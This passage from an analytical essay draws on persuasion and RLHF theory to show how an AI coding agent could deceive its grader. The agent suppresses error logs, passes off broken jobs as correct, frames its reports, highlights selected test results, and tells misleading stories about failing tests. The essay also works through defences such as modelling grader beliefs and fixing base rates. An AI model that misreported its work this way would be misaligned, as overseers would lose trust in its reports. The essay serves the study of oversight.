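More suspicion solves the problem if the installation is worth attempting, which is true when p is above 1/3. If p is lower, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but no value of h leads RLHF to that policy. Attempting the installation with errors suppressed always looks better to the grader than stopping, because a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping and a success is visible. If h is below the threshold, the agent makes this hidden attempt. If h is above it, the agent attempts the installation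 openly, although it will probably fail, because the grader would suspect a hidden failure if the agent stopped. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and h = 0.9, stopping is worth 1 but looks to the grader as if it were worth −4.4. The open attempt is worth −2.5 and the grader values it correctly, so RLHF selects it, and the added suspicion has only replaced deceptive inflation with overjustification.

### Paying for a log nobody wants

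In the second example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and can either stop or try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer logs only errors. A verbose setting also logs success, but the grader dislikes the long output. Compared with stopping, success with the default setting is worth 5, success with the verbose setting is worth 5 − r, and failure is worth −1, where r measures how much the grader dislikes the long output. When the log doesn't mention NumPy, the grader believes with probability d that the agent installed it using the default setting.

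Take p = 0.5 and r = 1. A quiet attempt is worth 2 on average, a verbose attempt 1.5 and stopping 0, so the agent should install NumPy quietly. To the grader, stopping looks like 5d, a verbose attempt like 1.5 and a quiet attempt like 2.5d − 0.5. The quiet attempt looks worse than stopping at every value of d, because its successes leave the same log as stopping and its failures show. RLHF therefore never selects the best policy, whatever the grader believes. It selects stopping if

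d > [p(6 − r) − 1] / 5

and verbose logging if d is lower. Here the threshold is 0.3. If the grader is trusting, with d = 0.9, the agent stops and gets credit for an installation it never attempted. If the grader is distrustful, with d = 0.1, the agent gives up 0.5 in true value to prove that it did the work.

The distrustful case is overjustification. The trusting case is deceptive inflation, and it also technically meets the definition of overjustification, because the grader would have underestimated the quiet attempt by 0.25 on average and stopping work removes that error.

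Lang and colleagues tested both thresholds in simulation. They fitted a reward model to the choices of a simulated grader and computed the best policy under it, holding p at 0.5 and varying r and the grader's belief. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four cases, where the agent used verbose logging although the theory predicted it would stop. The simulated grader follows the model's assumptions by construction, so these runs confirm the algebra but don't show how often real graders hold beliefs on the wrong side of a threshold.

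Sometimes no pattern of choices by the grader leads standard RLHF to the best action. In another appendix example, the agent has three actions. The first is the best, but it occasionally produces the outcome of the third. Otherwise it looks the same as the second, so the grader's choices can't favour one over the other. If the grader prefers the appearance these two share, the agent takes the second action, which produces it every time. If the grader prefers the third outcome, the agent takes the third action.

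### A grader who knows the exact policy

All of this disappears if the grader knows the policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly. Let B^π be the correct posterior probabilities when the agent follows policy π, and let P^π give the actual probabilities under that policy. Averaging the posteriors over the observations that the policy produces gives

Σ P^π(o) × B^π(s | o) = P^π(s)

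This is the earlier rule that posteriors average to the prior, applied to whole trajectories instead of "correct" and "broken". The average observed return is therefore Σ P^π(s) × G(s), which is J(π). The grader may still misjudge single trajectories, but its errors average to zero under every policy, so the policy with the highest average observed return also has the highest J. A grader who knew the policy could calculate its expected return without seeing a log.

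In the CUDA example, the correct h depends on the agent's policy. If the agent always suppresses errors, silence always means a hidden failure, so the correct h is 1. With r = 1 and p = 0.5, suppressing errors then appears to be worth 3, which is its true value. If the agent always stops, the correct h is 0 and stopping appears to be worth 1, which is also right. The grader would therefore have to revise its beliefs every time training changed the agent's policy. A reward model fitted to one batch of comparisons can't adjust in this way, because it reflects the beliefs that graders had when they made those comparisons.

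### Correcting for what the grader believed

Developers could instead leave the grader's beliefs as they are and account for them when interpreting the grader's choices. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with a 2017 experiment in which an AI system controlled a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developers know that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the approval as evidence that grasping is good and reward grasping.

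For a known belief matrix, Lang and colleagues determine exactly how much can be learned this way. The grader's choices reveal the value it places on each observation, up to a constant. These values are the product B·G, and the developers have to work backward to G. They can't do so completely if some change G′ to the return function satisfies B·G′ = 0, because the grader would make the same choices with G + G′ as with G. Some of these changes can be ruled out if the return is a sum of rewards for the individual states along the trajectory. The theorem says that the feedback determines G up to a constant and a set that Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity,

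ker B ∩ im Γ

Here ker B contains the changes that average to zero under the grader's beliefs at every observation, and im Γ contains those that some assignment of rewards to states could produce.

Random noise is easier to undo than concealment. Suppose one action is worth −1 and another is worth 2, and the grader sees a signal that identifies the action correctly two-thirds of the time. If the grader initially considers both actions equally likely, it values the two signals at 0 and 1. This gap is a third of the true one, so the developers can recover the true gap by multiplying by three.

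In the NumPy example, concealment is also harmless once the developers know the grader's beliefs. The only observation with two explanations is a log that shows Python and nothing about NumPy. From the grader's other ratings, the developers can work out how much worse a visible failure is than doing nothing when Python isn't installed. They can add this difference to the rating of a visible failure after installing Python to get the value of installing Python and stopping. The rating of the silent log is a weighted average of this value and the value of a quiet success. The developers know the weights, so they can solve for the value of a quiet success, which leaves zero ambiguity.

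In the CUDA example, by contrast, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the developers can learn only the average reward for the two kinds of success from the feedback. If the grader considers them equally likely, the feedback fits the true reward of 10 for each, but it also fits −10 for a success with normal logging and 30 for one with suppressed errors. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would suppress errors, even though the developers had modelled the grader's beliefs correctly.

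Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that uses the correct belief matrix, in four settings with r = 1.

| Setting | Standard RLHF | RLHF with belief matrix | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Install, suppress errors | Install, suppress errors | Install, log errors |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Install, log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.9 | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
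| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

The belief matrix restored the best policy in three of the four settings. The researchers attribute one of these successes, in the second row, to luck, since the CUDA example has the same ambiguity there as in the first row. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results.

The second row also shows that an agent trained this way can look worse to its grader than the uncorrected agent. Stopping is the right policy, but the grader underestimates it by 5.4 on average. Developers who judged the new method by the grader's approval would conclude that it had failed.

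The correction can even do harm. In an appendix example, actions *a* and *b* are equally good and look the same, while *c* is better and looks different. Standard RLHF correctly selects *c*, because every action looks as good as it is. Developers who use the belief matrix also have to consider return functions that assign a much higher value to *a* and a correspondingly lower value to *b*, and some of these rank *a* above *c*. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learning algorithm should choose among the return functions that fit the feedback, or how it could act cautiously when it can't tell them apart.

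### When the belief model is slightly wrong

No developer would know B exactly. If the ambiguity is zero, a small error in B leads to only a small error in the inferred return function G̃. Lang and colleagues prove that if the error in B has size at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, then

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ × ‖G‖ × XY(12XY² + 1)

where the bars measure size, Y is the size of B as it acts on the possible return functions, and X is large when very different return functions would lead to nearly the same feedback. The same bound limits how far the developers can misjudge the value of any policy.

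The factor X matters, as the NumPy example shows. Suppose that a distrustful grader's true d is 0.1 and the developers think it is 0.2. The silent log looks better than stopping by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The developers divide this by 0.2 and infer that a quiet success is worth 2.5, when the correct figure is 5. A quiet attempt then seems to be worth 0.75 and a verbose one 1.5, so the agent goes back to verbose logging, which undoes the correction. The same error of 0.1 is harmless with a trusting grader. If the true d is 0.9 and the developers think it is 1, they infer 4.5, and the agent still makes the right choice.

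### Beliefs about features

A belief matrix needs a column for every possible trajectory and can differ between graders. People also don't keep probabilities for millions of possible command sequences in mind. Lang and Forré replace trajectories with features, the general properties that a grader cares about. Each trajectory has a list of true feature strengths, and each observation has a list of the strengths the grader believes are present. The true return is the sum of the true strengths, each multiplied by the value the grader places on that feature. The grader's rating is the same sum calculated with the believed strengths.

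In one of their examples, the features of a piece of code are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The grader rates four samples and believes that none has a vulnerability, but one does. Its ratings therefore contain no information about how it values vulnerabilities, and a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly. If a fifth sample looks the same to the grader as the flawed one, except that the grader notices its vulnerability, the difference between the two ratings is the value the grader places on a vulnerability. The developers can also apply this value to the vulnerability the grader missed, as long as they know that the grader missed it.

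More generally, the feedback determines the return function if every trajectory's true feature list is a weighted sum of the feature lists that the grader infers from some of the observations. Lang and Forré call such a belief model complete. A grader who meets this condition can still make mistakes, but the ratings must contain enough information about each feature that matters.

Prior knowledge can resolve some of the ambiguity that feedback leaves. In a two-by-two grid where an agent moves a hand to press a button, a grader who views the scene from below can't tell certain mirror-image positions apart. The feedback alone can't rule out a reward for pressing in one position and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image. The developers can remove this ambiguity by assuming that the grader doesn't care about the scene's orientation.

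The method requires developers to know both the true features of each trajectory and what the grader believes about them. This requirement is hard to meet when an agent's work is too complex for people to check, which is when the method would be most useful. Lang and Forré relax it with a "covering model", a richer model that can represent every combination of true returns and ratings that the grader's own belief model allows. If the covering model is complete, developers can use it to recover the true return without knowing the grader's own features. But a richer model leaves at least as much ambiguity, so completeness is harder to achieve.

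They suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model. This would work if a linear map could translate these representations into the grader's features, both for what happened and for what the grader believes happened. Work on sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal activity to concepts that people can interpret, gives them some reason to think such a map may exist. The proposal is preliminary, and their paper has no experiments.

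Neither model includes graders' beliefs about what the agent will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which a person prefers one of two paths because they wrongly expect the trained agent to act optimally, and their preference leads to a worse policy. For instance, a path along a cliff edge may be the better choice for an agent that never slips, but not for one that sometimes does. The paper also reports a study in which priming human participants with different beliefs about the agent's capabilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. A belief model that developers fit to graders under one set of instructions may therefore be wrong for the same graders under another.

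## Framing: changing how the grader reads the same evidence

If instructions about an agent's abilities can change how people grade it, the agent's own description of its work can do so too. Bayes' rule in terms of odds shows where such a description acts:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | correct) / P(report | broken)

In the coding example, the odds before the grader sees the log are 0.3/0.7. A clean test log multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, giving the posterior of 0.66. Framing changes one of the terms on the right and leaves the log alone, whereas withholding changes the log. If an opening paragraph about careful engineering raises the grader's starting belief from 0.3 to 0.4, the same clean log raises it to 0.75. If the agent explains that a failing test is out of date, the grader may treat the failure as weaker evidence of a bug.

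### Choosing a starting belief, then a report

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to the Bayesian persuasion model. The agent first chooses a framing, such as a standard introduction to all its reports, which gives the grader a prior that need not follow from Bayes' rule. The agent can choose the framing but not how people react to it. It then commits to a reporting policy, and the grader, who knows the policy, uses Bayes' rule to update from the framed prior. The framing can't depend on the state, because an introduction that the agent used only for good work would itself be evidence that the work was good. To support the idea that framing affects beliefs, the paper cites an experiment in which people played the same game differently depending on whether the researchers called it the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game".

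Suppose that 30 percent of jobs are correct but the introduction leads the grader to start at 0.4. The agent reports every correct job as correct, along with a fraction x of the broken ones. The grader's posterior after reading "correct" is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6x)

which reaches the approval threshold of 0.5 as long as x is at most 2/3. Without the framing, the limit was 3/7. The approval rate depends on how many jobs really are correct, so it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 77 percent, up from 60 percent. The grader thinks that half of the approved work is correct, but the true share is 0.3 / 0.767, or about 39 percent.

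| Grader's starting belief | Broken jobs passed off | Approval rate | Approved work that is correct | Jobs the grader judges correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| 0.3 (true rate) | 43% | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 77% | 39% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The grader who starts at 0.4 would do better to ignore the reports and reject every job, which would be right 70 percent of the time.

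The first row shows that undue pessimism can help the grader. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds the same pattern in a model of a receiver with a mistaken prior. A receiver who overestimates how likely the two parties are to want the same action is easier to persuade, and the opposite mistake helps the receiver at the sender's expense. In the grading example, both parties want approval when the work is correct. Pessimism helps because the agent has to admit to more broken jobs to win any approval. But if the agent can't adjust its reports and has only the imperfect test log, a grader who starts below 0.18 rejects even clean logs.

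With reports that the agent can't adjust, framing matters only near such turning points. The grader approves clean logs if its starting belief is at least 0.18 and failing logs if it is at least 0.89. Moving that belief from 0.3 to 0.4 changes nothing, but the approval rate jumps from 0 to 41 percent at 0.18 and from 41 to 100 percent at 0.89. Dütting and colleagues prove that jumps like these almost always exist if some report can occur in every state. In their example, a prosecutor recommends convicting every guilty defendant and half of the innocent ones. (The paper's wording swaps the two groups, but its numbers fit this version.) Raising the judge's prior probability of guilt from 0.33 to 1/3 raises the conviction rate from 0 to about 0.66. They also prove that with many states, finding the best framing for a fixed reporting policy is NP-hard, even approximately, so no efficient algorithm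 can do it in every case unless P = NP.

Choosing the framing and the reporting policy together is easier. The agent's best reward then changes continuously with the grader's starting belief, so a small error in predicting the effect of a framing need not lose the agent much reward. Suppose the agent expects its introduction to move the grader to 0.4, but the grader moves only to 0.39. If the agent passes off two-thirds of the broken jobs, the grader's posterior is 0.49 and the agent wins no approvals. If the agent leaves a margin by designing its reports for a grader at 0.38, it passes off 61 percent of the broken jobs and wins approval 73 percent of the time. When the agent's payoff depends only on what the grader does, and framing can produce any belief, the paper shows how to compute the best combination efficiently. In the coding example, the agent does best by moving the grader to 0.5,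 after which the grader approves everything.

The hardness result is about finding the best framing, but training can reinforce any framing the agent tries that raises the reward. The rule that reinforces shortened logs will reinforce a favourable introduction in the same way.

### Language models as a test audience

To search for framings in practice, the agent needs to know what belief a text will produce. Dütting and colleagues estimate this with language models. One model writes a slogan and product description for a fictional clothing brand. A second estimates what a target customer would then believe about the products, and a third scores the text for accuracy. A standard solver finds the best discount policy for the estimated belief, where the discounts correspond to the report. The first model then revises its text based on the result.

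The researchers compared the estimates with human judgements for one text, from the clothing company Patagonia. They asked 55 people to compare pairs of possible product types and fitted a probability distribution to the answers. GPT-5.2's estimate was very close to this distribution, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the possibilities in the same order. In the search, both models found text that scored higher than Patagonia's for the fictional brand's target customers. But GPT-5.2 supplied the beliefs used to calculate those scores, so the scores don't show that the new text would change people's beliefs. The participants also judged how a target customer would see the brand rather than reporting their own beliefs.

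### Why a linear grade no longer protects

If the grade equals the grader's posterior and the grader starts from the true rate of 0.3, the agent averages 0.3 whatever it reports. If the grader starts from 0.4, the agent averages 0.4 by reporting nothing after the introduction, about 0.35 (0.75 × 0.41 + 0.08 × 0.59) by showing the imperfect test log, and 0.3 by disclosing everything. The persuasion gain is therefore 0.1, which the agent gets by reporting nothing more.

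*Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) shows that this pattern is general. It proves that when two people reason by Bayes' rule from different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's average belief closer to their own prior. If one of the priors is the true rate, evidence on average reduces the other person's error, so an agent that benefits from the error does best to provide as little evidence as possible.

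This always holds for a state with two values. With more values, the theorem requires evidence that can be ranked from bad news to good news. The politician's pilot test, which raised the bureaucrat's expected effort from 1.7 to 1.8, doesn't meet this requirement because a result of "not 1.5" points to both the lowest benefit and the highest. An agent may do even better when such evidence is available than by staying silent.

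A convex grade is less vulnerable to framing. With a grade of p², full disclosure remains the agent's best policy until framing pushes the starting belief above about 0.46. At 0.5, the agent does best to pass off one in seven broken jobs as working, but this raises its average grade only from 0.3 to 0.306.

### Stories about evidence the grader already has

Framing can also change what the grader takes the evidence to mean. In the model in *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), a persuader and a receiver see the same data, and the persuader offers a story about how the data arose. The receiver adopts the story if it makes the data at least as likely as the receiver's own explanation does.

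In the paper's main example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate equally likely. If one rate governs all five startups, the investor should expect the sixth to succeed with probability 4/7, or 57 percent. The entrepreneur suggests that the rate changed after the second failure, so that only the last three startups count, and the forecast rises to 4/5, or 80 percent. The investor prefers this explanation because it gives the whole record a probability of 1/12, compared with 1/60 under a single rate, even if the rate never changed. Similarly, a coding agent whose unreliable program failed two test runs and then passed three could claim to have fixed the bug in between.

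A story has to fit the data, which limits how far it can move the grader. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is P(log | correct) × 0.3 / P(log), so it can't exceed 0.3 / P(log). In the coding example, the grader expects a failing log 59 percent of the time. A story that fits at least as well can therefore raise the posterior after a failing log to at most 0.3 / 0.59, or about 0.51. That is just enough for approval, whereas without the story the grader would have put the probability at 0.05. To reach 0.51, the story must claim that the tests fail on every correct program, perhaps because they check an old interface, and on about 41 percent of broken ones. Many reviewers would refuse to consider such a story, and the model accounts for this by restricting which stories a receiver will consider.

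A persuader's story can also help the receiver. In the *Online Appendix* to their paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the story's effect on the receiver into two parts. The "information component" is the value of replacing the receiver's own explanation with the true one, and the "framing component" is the effect of then replacing the true explanation with the persuader's. The framing component can't benefit the receiver on average, but the information component can outweigh it if the receiver would otherwise have misread the data.

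Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory with people acting as financial advisers and investors. Both saw ten years of a company's successes and failures and knew that its chief executive had changed once. The adviser sent the investor three numbers: the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. Some advisers earned more if the investor overestimated the current success rate, and others if the investor underestimated it. Investors' estimates moved in the direction the adviser wanted, even when the adviser had no extra information. When investors in one task had to choose between the true explanation and an adviser's, they chose the adviser's 49 percent of the time.

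### Highlighting for naive and sophisticated readers

An agent can include every test result in its report and still direct a busy grader to only a few of them. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that shows a reader a small number of a case's features. A naive reader updates on the values shown and ignores how the algorithm chose them, while a sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and accounts for it.

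Suppose the coding agent runs its imperfect tests three times, with independent results, and highlights a clean run if there is one. A correct program almost always produces at least one clean run, and a broken program does so 49 percent of the time. A naive grader treats the highlighted run as the only one and computes the usual 0.66 probability that the program is correct. It therefore approves 64 percent of all jobs, although only 47 percent of those approved are correct. A sophisticated grader computes the correct probability of 0.47 and rejects these jobs.

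Guo and Spiess assume that the algorithm's objective is to help the reader, but sophisticated and naive readers still need different treatment. In one example, a case has one feature worth 0 or 1 and another worth 0 or 9, with all combinations equally likely, and the algorithm may show only one. It shows the first feature if their sum is odd and the second if it is even. A sophisticated reader can use this rule to work out both values. A naive reader guesses the average for the hidden feature, with a mean squared error of 10.25. If the algorithm always showed the second feature, the naive reader's error would fall to 0.25.

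More information can also make a naive reader's beliefs less accurate. Suppose there are two modules, and it is equally likely that neither is broken, only the first is, or only the second is. Before seeing any evidence, a reader gives each module a 1/3 chance of being broken. If both work and the algorithm shows that the first one does, a naive reader raises the probability for the second to 1/2, and the total squared error rises from 2/9 to 1/4.

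The researchers ran simulations with data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. They measured a simulated naive reader's error in estimating each home's price and other features, scaled so that an uninformed reader's error is 1.

| What the algorithm shows | Naive reader's error |
|---|---|
| The same feature for every home | 0.76 |
| One feature chosen for each home | 0.39 |
| The same ten features for every home | 0.39 |
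| Ten features chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 features other than price | 0.24 |
| As many chosen features as help, typically 25 | 0.13 |

One well-chosen feature was about as useful as ten fixed ones. The algorithm knew each home's price and could pick true facts that led the reader toward it. An agent with other aims could use the same freedom to lead the reader away from it. With a naive reader, the agent would also find the right features easily, because the reader's reaction to a set of features doesn't depend on the selection rule and the agent can try each small set in turn. For sophisticated readers, Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best rule is NP-hard even if the algorithm shows only one feature.

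Sophistication was less useful on the real housing data. With three chosen features, the simulated sophisticated reader had an error of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for the naive reader. The sophisticated reader did better on artificial data drawn from the statistical model it relied on, and Guo and Spiess attribute the difference to how poorly that model fits real homes. A grader who corrects for selection using a wrong model of the cases can end up no better off than one who doesn't correct at all.

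*Causal Persuasion* (2026) drops the assumption of shared aims. In its model, the sender chooses which variables to show and wants the receiver to believe that one variable causes another. A naive receiver accepts any causal story consistent with the data shown, while a sophisticated one accepts it only if the data rule out every alternative. If a coding agent shows that modules it rewrote have fewer bugs, a naive grader may credit the rewriting. A sophisticated grader would first want to rule out that the agent chose the easier modules.

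### Fixing the starting belief from outside the report

Framing no longer benefits the agent if it can't influence the grader's starting belief or how the grader weighs each kind of evidence. The grader could take the starting belief of 0.3 from checks of earlier jobs and disregard the introduction. A standard report form could list how often correct and broken programs have produced a log like the one attached, so that the agent's story about tests that fail on correct work would not change how the grader reads the log. The approval rate then falls from 77 percent back to 60 percent, and the gain under a linear grade disappears. Under a threshold, the agent still gains by reporting selectively. The base rate must also be accurate, because an outdated figure of 0.4 has the same effect as a framing that produces 0.4.

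Some theory supports relying on outside information. Kartik and colleagues show that a sender has less to gain from costly falsification when the receiver gets better independent information. In the linear example, an independent test log roughly halves the gain from framing, from 0.1 to 0.05.

The experimental evidence is less encouraging. Barron and Fries tried three ways to protect investors. They asked some to write down their own explanation of the data before hearing from the adviser, told others what the adviser stood to earn, and gave a third group private data. None of these measures brought the average investor closer to the truth. Writing an explanation first is the closest to fixing a starting belief, but those investors formed their beliefs from the same ambiguous data and were free to abandon them. The experiment didn't test giving investors a reliable base rate from an outside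 source. It does suggest that a uniform format is not enough by itself, since every adviser was limited to three numbers.

The order in which graders see evidence may also matter. The Evidence-Based Investor describes a May 2026 working paper by Robin Musolff, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann, which found that a false statistic had almost no effect on people's beliefs after it was corrected, while a false story continued to influence them. If graders react the same way, they should see the base rate before they read the agent's account of its work.

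## Commitment by the agent and by the grader

To win approval for 60 of its 100 jobs, the coding agent has to admit that the other 40 are broken. With each admission, it gives up an approval it might have gotten by writing "correct". In the theory so far, the agent makes these admissions anyway because it is bound to the reporting policy it announced. If nothing binds it, the agent stops admitting that jobs are broken, and the grader stops approving its work. The grader can also bind itself, and the agent may then disclose everything.

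### Claims that cost nothing

Suppose the agent sees whether a job is correct and then writes whatever it likes, and the grader cannot check it. Economists call this cheap talk, a model Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel pioneered in 1982. If the word "correct" won approval, the agent would write it on all 100 jobs. A grader who expects this still believes each job has a 0.3 probability of being correct and rejects everything, so the approval rate falls from 60 percent to zero.

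Having more reports to choose from doesn't help the agent. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, analyse senders who care only about the receiver's action, not the state. Such an agent uses several reports only if they all earn the same reward, since otherwise it would drop the less rewarding ones. The grader's posteriors average to 0.3, so at least one report leaves the grader's posterior at 0.3 or below and earns nothing. The others must then earn nothing too.

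With commitment, the agent's best reward was the height, at the prior, of the highest straight line joining two points on the graph of the grade function. Lipnowski and Ravid show that without commitment the agent can use only horizontal lines. If the grade never falls as the posterior rises, horizontal lines don't help, so the agent gets the grade the prior alone would earn. The four grades considered earlier compare as follows at a prior of 0.3.

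| Grade | Best reward with commitment | Best reward with cheap talk |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, p | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Convex, p² | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Concave, √p | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 0.60 | 0 |

The convex grade makes full disclosure the best policy only for an agent that can commit. Without commitment, an agent with a broken job earns 0 for an honest report and 1 for a claim of success that the grader believes, so the grader can't rely on the claim and learns nothing. With the threshold grade, the grader loses nothing when the agent's commitment fails, because the 60 percent policy never improved the grader's accuracy.

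Cheap talk can still carry information when the grader has more than two options. In an example from Lipnowski and Ravid, a lawmaker can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. One reform is good and the other bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be good. A think tank knows which reform is good, but it values reform 2 at 2, reform 1 at 1 and inaction at 0. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. It gains credibility by making that recommendation less informative, recommending reform 2 whenever that reform is good and a third of the time when it is bad. The recommendation then leaves the lawmaker exactly 75 percent sure that reform 2 is good, and so indifferent between passing it and doing nothing. The lawmaker passes it half the time. Both recommendations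 are then worth 1 to the think tank, so it gains nothing by switching from one to the other. If it could commit to a reporting rule in advance, it could average 5/3.

### When the announced rule governs only some reports

Real arrangements may fall between full commitment and none. A script might compile some reports from the test results by a published rule while the agent writes the rest, without the grader knowing which are which. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this case in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*. The sender announces a reporting rule, which produces the message with probability c. Otherwise the sender sees the state and chooses the message itself.

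Of the coding agent's 70 broken jobs, 70(1 − c) escape the rule, and the agent reports all of these as correct. The grader approves jobs with that label only if at most 30 of them are broken, to match the 30 that are correct. The agent can therefore win approval only if

70(1 − c) ≤ 30, or c ≥ 4/7

Above this level the approval rate stays at 60 percent, because the agent can offset its tampering by announcing a stricter rule. Under that rule, the agent may pass off as working a fraction 1 − 4/(7c) of the broken jobs the rule covers. This fraction is 43 percent when c is 1, 29 percent when c is 0.8, and zero when c is 4/7. Just below 4/7, even a perfectly honest rule can't make up for the tampering, and the approval rate drops to zero.

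Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They prove that one occurs at some prior and some level of credibility unless the sender gets its favourite outcome even from a receiver who knows the state. Collapses at c = 1 are rare, so a small doubt about the agent's commitment usually lowers its payoff only slightly. That result assumes the sender can pick the equilibrium it prefers. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, 2024) drop this assumption and find that, for almost all receiver preferences in finite models, a nearly credible sender gets close to its full-commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

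Weaker commitment can help the grader. In the 2022 paper's main example, a government wants a firm to invest, and the firm can invest 0, 1 or 2. The economy is good with probability 1/2. The firm invests 2 if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is good, and nothing if it is at least 75 percent sure that the economy is bad. With full credibility, the government's central bank issues a vague report that leaves the firm either 75 or 25 percent sure that the economy is good. Average investment is 1.5, and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as without the report. When credibility falls to c = 2/3, the vague report would no longer persuade the firm to invest 2, so the government commissions a fully revealing one. Average investment falls to 4/3, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. The coding reviewer gets no such benefit, because the agent's unfavourable reports already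 reveal that a job is broken, so lower credibility cannot make them more informative.

An agent can also carry out its announced test faithfully but undermine it by running other tests in private and showing only some of the outcomes. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) considers a sender who can do this. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run, and the sender could gain by selecting among them, no equilibrium gives the sender the full-commitment payoff.

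### A grader who sees only the pass rate

A reviewer who can't inspect the agent's policy may still know how often it reports success. Lin and Liu (2022) point out in *Credible Persuasion* that many universities publish their grade distributions, although outsiders can't observe how they assign the grades. In their model, the sender can depart from its announced policy as long as it sends each message as often as the announced policy would. A policy is credible if no such departure benefits the sender. Under this constraint, the coding agent can't write "correct" on every job, because its pass rate would rise from 60 to 100 percent. It can only swap labels, marking one more broken job "correct" for each correct job it marks as broken.

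For the 60 percent policy, a swap doesn't pay if

u(correct, approved) + u(broken, rejected) ≥ u(broken, approved) + u(correct, rejected)

where u is the sender's payoff. Lin and Liu give two examples with the same prior and threshold as the coding agent's. A used-car seller gets 2 for any sale, but an unsold car is worth 1 to the seller if it is good and nothing if it is bad. The left side is 2 and the right side 3, so the seller gains by passing 60 bad cars and keeping all 30 good ones. Buyers anticipate this and buy nothing. A school gets 2 for placing a strong student, 1 for placing a weak one and nothing otherwise. The left side is 2 and the right side 1, so the school keeps to its policy.

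For a coding agent that gets 1 for any approval, both sides equal 1. Lin and Liu show that every policy is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. Publishing the pass rate therefore restores the 60 percent approval rate that the agent lost under cheap talk.

This result is fragile for a trained agent, because a tie gives it no reason to follow the policy or depart from it. If the agent filled its quota of 60 passes at random, only 18 of the approved jobs would be correct, and the grader would be right about 46 jobs in 100. The agent's reward would stay the same as long as the grader kept trusting the label, so training would not correct this behaviour. Even a small bonus for approved work that later proves correct would break the tie in the grader's favour. The chance to resubmit rejected work could break it the other way. If correct jobs did better on the second attempt,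 the agent, like the car seller, would have something to gain from holding good work back.

### Whether fixed weights bind the agent

Collina and colleagues treat a deployed model's fixed weights as a commitment. The weights do keep the model's policy constant, but a reviewer can't read the policy off them and has to learn from experience how reliable a report of "correct" is. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies this situation, with the grader as the "learning agent" of the title. Over T rounds, the grader uses a learning algorithm to decide how to respond to each report, and the agent chooses its policy without announcing it or committing to it.

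The results depend on the grader's regret, meaning how much more it would have earned over all T rounds with the best fixed rule for turning reports into decisions. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Against such a grader, an agent that keeps to one suitable policy earns on average at least

U* − C × √(Regret / T)

where U* is the best reward under full commitment, 0.6 in the running example, and C is a constant that depends on the payoffs and the prior. The grader doesn't need to know the prior or the policy. Convergence can be slow, however. Standard algorithms have regret that grows with √T, so the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only with the fourth root of T, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many jobs.

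The agent has to leave a margin for a grader who is still learning. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, illustrate this with the original prosecutor and judge. A judge who responds only approximately may acquit at a posterior of 0.5, so the prosecutor does better to aim slightly higher. A coding agent that aims for 0.55 passes off 35 percent of its broken jobs as working and gets approval 55 percent of the time.

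A little unreliability in the grader can cost the agent far more than it costs the grader. Let the grader earn 1 for approving a correct job, lose 1 for approving a broken one and get 0 for rejecting. If its average loss from imperfect decisions is 0.01 per job, a formula from Lin and Chen limits what the agent can be sure of to

0.6 − 2√(0.6 × 0.01) + 0.01 ≈ 0.455

In the worst case, the agent aims for a posterior of 0.57, and the grader still rejects 13 percent of the jobs reported as correct.

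Fixed weights can therefore serve as a commitment if they stay fixed for long enough and the grader eventually learns how its decisions turned out. A reviewer who never discovers the bugs in approved work cannot learn from having approved it.

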